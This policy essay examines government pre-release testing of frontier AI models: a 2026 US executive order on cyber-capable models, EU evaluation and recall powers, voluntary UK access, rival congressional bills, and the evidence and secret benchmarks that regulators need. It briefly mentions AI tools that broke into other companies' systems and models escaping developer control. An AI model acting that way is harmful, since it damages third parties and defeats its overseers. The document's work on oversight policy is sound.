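President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order's text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of cyberattack skills and a voluntary framework for developers. For a developer, the process would go roughly like this:

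1. The developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyberattack skills reach a threshold that the agencies set.
2. The agencies assess the model on the classified benchmark.
3. The NSA's director decides whether it is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
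4. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give the model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could start testing on 30 January. It could presumably keep testing during March if the developer agreed.

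Designation as a covered model leads to early access and does not mean that the model has failed a test. The order gives the agencies no power to demand a repair or a delay, and it states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for new models. The benchmark covers only cyberattack skills, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a dangerous biological virus could fall outside the process.

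The choice of trusted partners affects organisations that will never build a model. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, because these organisations will face attackers who use similar models. It does not specify how a utility qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A utility that the government turned down could then at least see the reason.

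### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary AI safety tests were final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. More than a month later, the White House still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

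The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is a reasonable case for hiding the test tasks, but hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. If the procedure is hidden, a small developer can't tell whether its next model is likely to be covered, and a state or sector regulator can't rely on a designation because it doesn't know what it means.

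The framework may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government approved a broad launch about 12 days later.

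The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a firm critic of this administration, but the timing supports much of its argument. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company in dispute with the government. That doesn't prove OpenAI acted out of fear, and the centre accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But neither company could point to a published standard its model had met, or a set procedure for challenging the decision. The centre wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

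### Legal powers in Europe and voluntary access in Britain

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the right to evaluate general-purpose models when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies with the act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic" risk, one serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so it doesn't need its own large testing staff. It can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

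A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or recall the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how it will use its powers. The powers apply to developers that put models on the EU market, so they don't guarantee the office access to a model before release.

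UK AISI has no comparable right and depends on developers' consent. Even so, it has tested some of the most capable models with their safeguards off, which is deeper access than a legal minimum might provide. Developers get free expert testing and a respected opinion in return. But a developer can stop cooperating when it expects an unwelcome result.

The US government has reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models first. If a developer finished a model six weeks before launch and American agencies had exclusive access for the first 30 days, the British institute would have 12 days left. That is enough time to run an existing test, such as the Zero Energy cyber range, but hardly enough to investigate a surprising result. The agencies and the institute could avoid the delay by testing separate copies at the same time.

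Evaluators in different countries can also share results, but only if they test in the same way. The international network of AI institutes has run joint exercises since November 2024, and found that small differences in settings, such as how many attempts the model gets and how much randomness is allowed in its answers, can change a score. Its tests in several languages also showed that evaluators need native speakers to check the translated questions and the judge model's grades. When testing AI agents, evaluators had to examine the steps the agents took as well as the outcome. A regulator who wants to rely on a foreign result should therefore ask for the full settings and a sample of transcripts.

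### The bills in Congress and Anthropic's draft

Three bills would give American evaluators firmer access. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would let the government block dangerous models but differ on who would test them. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October 2026.

| | Who tests or verifies | Rule before release | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
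| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards | Yes, by the commerce secretary |
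| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Periodic evaluation of companies and models | Only for an imminent risk above a set level of harm |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. That version had two kinds of outside check. Licensed organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. Both checks concern the framework, so a company could pass them and still release a model with a fault that its framework did not cover. For that case, the July text relied on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that these let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model, even one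 used only inside the company.

Developers would also have had to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks. The information on intended uses could help buyers as well as regulators. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of these subjects, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

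California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which gives the state documents to check but no right to test a model. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the most access. Government staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. CAISSI could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The bill would also include civil penalties and due process, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But apart from the secretary's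 emergency powers, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, inspectors might not start work until September 2028.

Anthropic's draft is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this safeguard is weak, because an auditor may still want to be hired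 again the next year.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right about the threshold, because in June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without first having to prove to a court that a disaster was imminent. But the threshold would also make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

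The word "imminent" would also be difficult for evaluators. A test can show that a model can take over a company's network, but not that someone is about to use it for that, which depends on criminals' plans and on how well the company defends itself. A law that let the government act when a model has a severe ability and weak safeguards would fit the evidence that laboratories can produce.

A right to test is also of little use without enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposal, in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Suppose companies released 40 important models a year and each needed a team of six for 30 working days. At about 220 working days a year, the centre would need six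 teams, or 36 people, slightly more than its budget can support. Even those teams would keep up only if releases were evenly spaced. If ten models arrived together, four would have to wait, and their developers could release them untested.

The institute adds that government assessment might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress pays for the staff.

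### Evidence that can support a decision

A regulator who restricts a model may have to defend the decision in court. American judges can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency doesn't explain how the facts led to it. When federal judges decide whether to admit expert testimony, they consider whether the method can be tested and how often it errs. Those rules don't bind agencies directly, but they are a useful guide to what a laboratory should provide.

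The result should hold when the test is repeated. Suppose a grid regulator allows one alarm summary in 1,000 to omit the initiating event. A laboratory tests 6,000 separate alarm floods and finds 12 omissions, or two per 1,000. A second laboratory runs the same test on 6,000 new floods and finds five omissions, or about 0.8 per 1,000, which is within the limit.

| | Omissions | Rate per 1,000 | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
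|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 12 in 6,000 | 2.0 | 1.03 to 3.5 |
| Second laboratory | 5 in 6,000 | 0.8 | 0.27 to 1.9 |
| Both together | 17 in 12,000 | 1.4 | 0.83 to 2.3 |

The first result alone is just enough to show a breach of the limit. The difference between the two laboratories' results could be due to chance, and together they prove neither a breach nor that the model is good enough. A regulator who has to prove a fault would lose this case, but one who can require the utility to prove that the model is reliable could still refuse approval.

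These ranges account only for chance. The laboratory should also report how often its test environment fails and how often its grading is wrong, based on a sample that people have checked. If a judge model found the 12 omissions and two were false alarms, the first laboratory's range would start at 0.8 per 1,000, which is below the limit.

The regulator needs to know exactly what the laboratory tested. If the laboratory has the weights, it can record a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different code, so anyone with the file can check that it is the same model. Without the weights, as with a closed model, the laboratory has to record the developer's version name, the date, the system prompt, the filters and the settings, and ask the developer to certify that they match the product on sale. Repeating a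 few hundred of the test prompts each month may reveal an unannounced change.

The developer should also get the transcripts and a fixed time to reply, perhaps ten working days. Developers have a motive to make excuses, but they also know their models well and may spot a real mistake, such as a wrong setting or an impossible task. The reply should appear beside the finding, but the developer should not have a veto like the one OpenAI could have used over METR's GPT-5 report. In an emergency, the regulator could impose a short restriction first and hear the developer's response soon afterwards.

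Not every decision needs all of this evidence. It should be stronger when a mistake would cost more:

| Regulator's action | Evidence that would usually be enough |
|---|---|
| Ask the developer for an explanation | One transcript of a serious fault |
| Require a warning or a repair | A fault that the evaluator can reproduce on a recorded version |
| Forbid a particular use | A failure rate clearly above the limit for that use, with known grading errors |
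| Block the model for everyone | A severe ability that a second team has confirmed, tests showing that the safeguards fail, and the developer's reply |

### Secret tests

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training a model on the answers. If a model can solve half of a certain kind of task and has memorised the answers to 100 of 200 public questions, it will score about 75% instead of 50%, and a regulator would overestimate its ability. Secrecy also keeps dangerous information in questions about weapons away from people who might use it.

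But secrecy also makes wrong answer keys harder to find. Testing can expose the questions too, because an evaluator who sends them to a closed model through the developer's interface may leave copies in the developer's logs. The evaluator should either run the test in a closed environment, get the developer to promise to delete the copies, or treat the questions as no longer secret.

An evaluator can keep most of the benefit of secret questions and still allow some checking. It could write 300 questions, publish 100 chosen at random and keep the other 200 secret. Outside experts can check the published ones for errors. If they find five bad questions, the share of bad questions in the whole set is probably between about 2% and 11%, which gives the regulator a rough error rate for the secret ones too. The public questions also help detect memorising. If a new model scores 80% on them and 60%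 on the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public set, deliberately or not.

The evaluator could also publish a hash of the secret questions and answers before testing starts. When it retires the questions a year or two later, it can release the whole set, and anyone can use the hash to check that nobody altered the set after seeing the results. Questions about weapons can't be released, so cleared reviewers from another organisation would have to check those. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed assessors could do this for the NSA's benchmark.

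These reasons for hiding questions don't apply to the rest of the process. A government can publish who decides, what a designation leads to, how often the grading is wrong and how a developer can appeal, without revealing any answers. Executive Order 14409 outlines who decides, but the public does not have the framework that should supply most of the rest.
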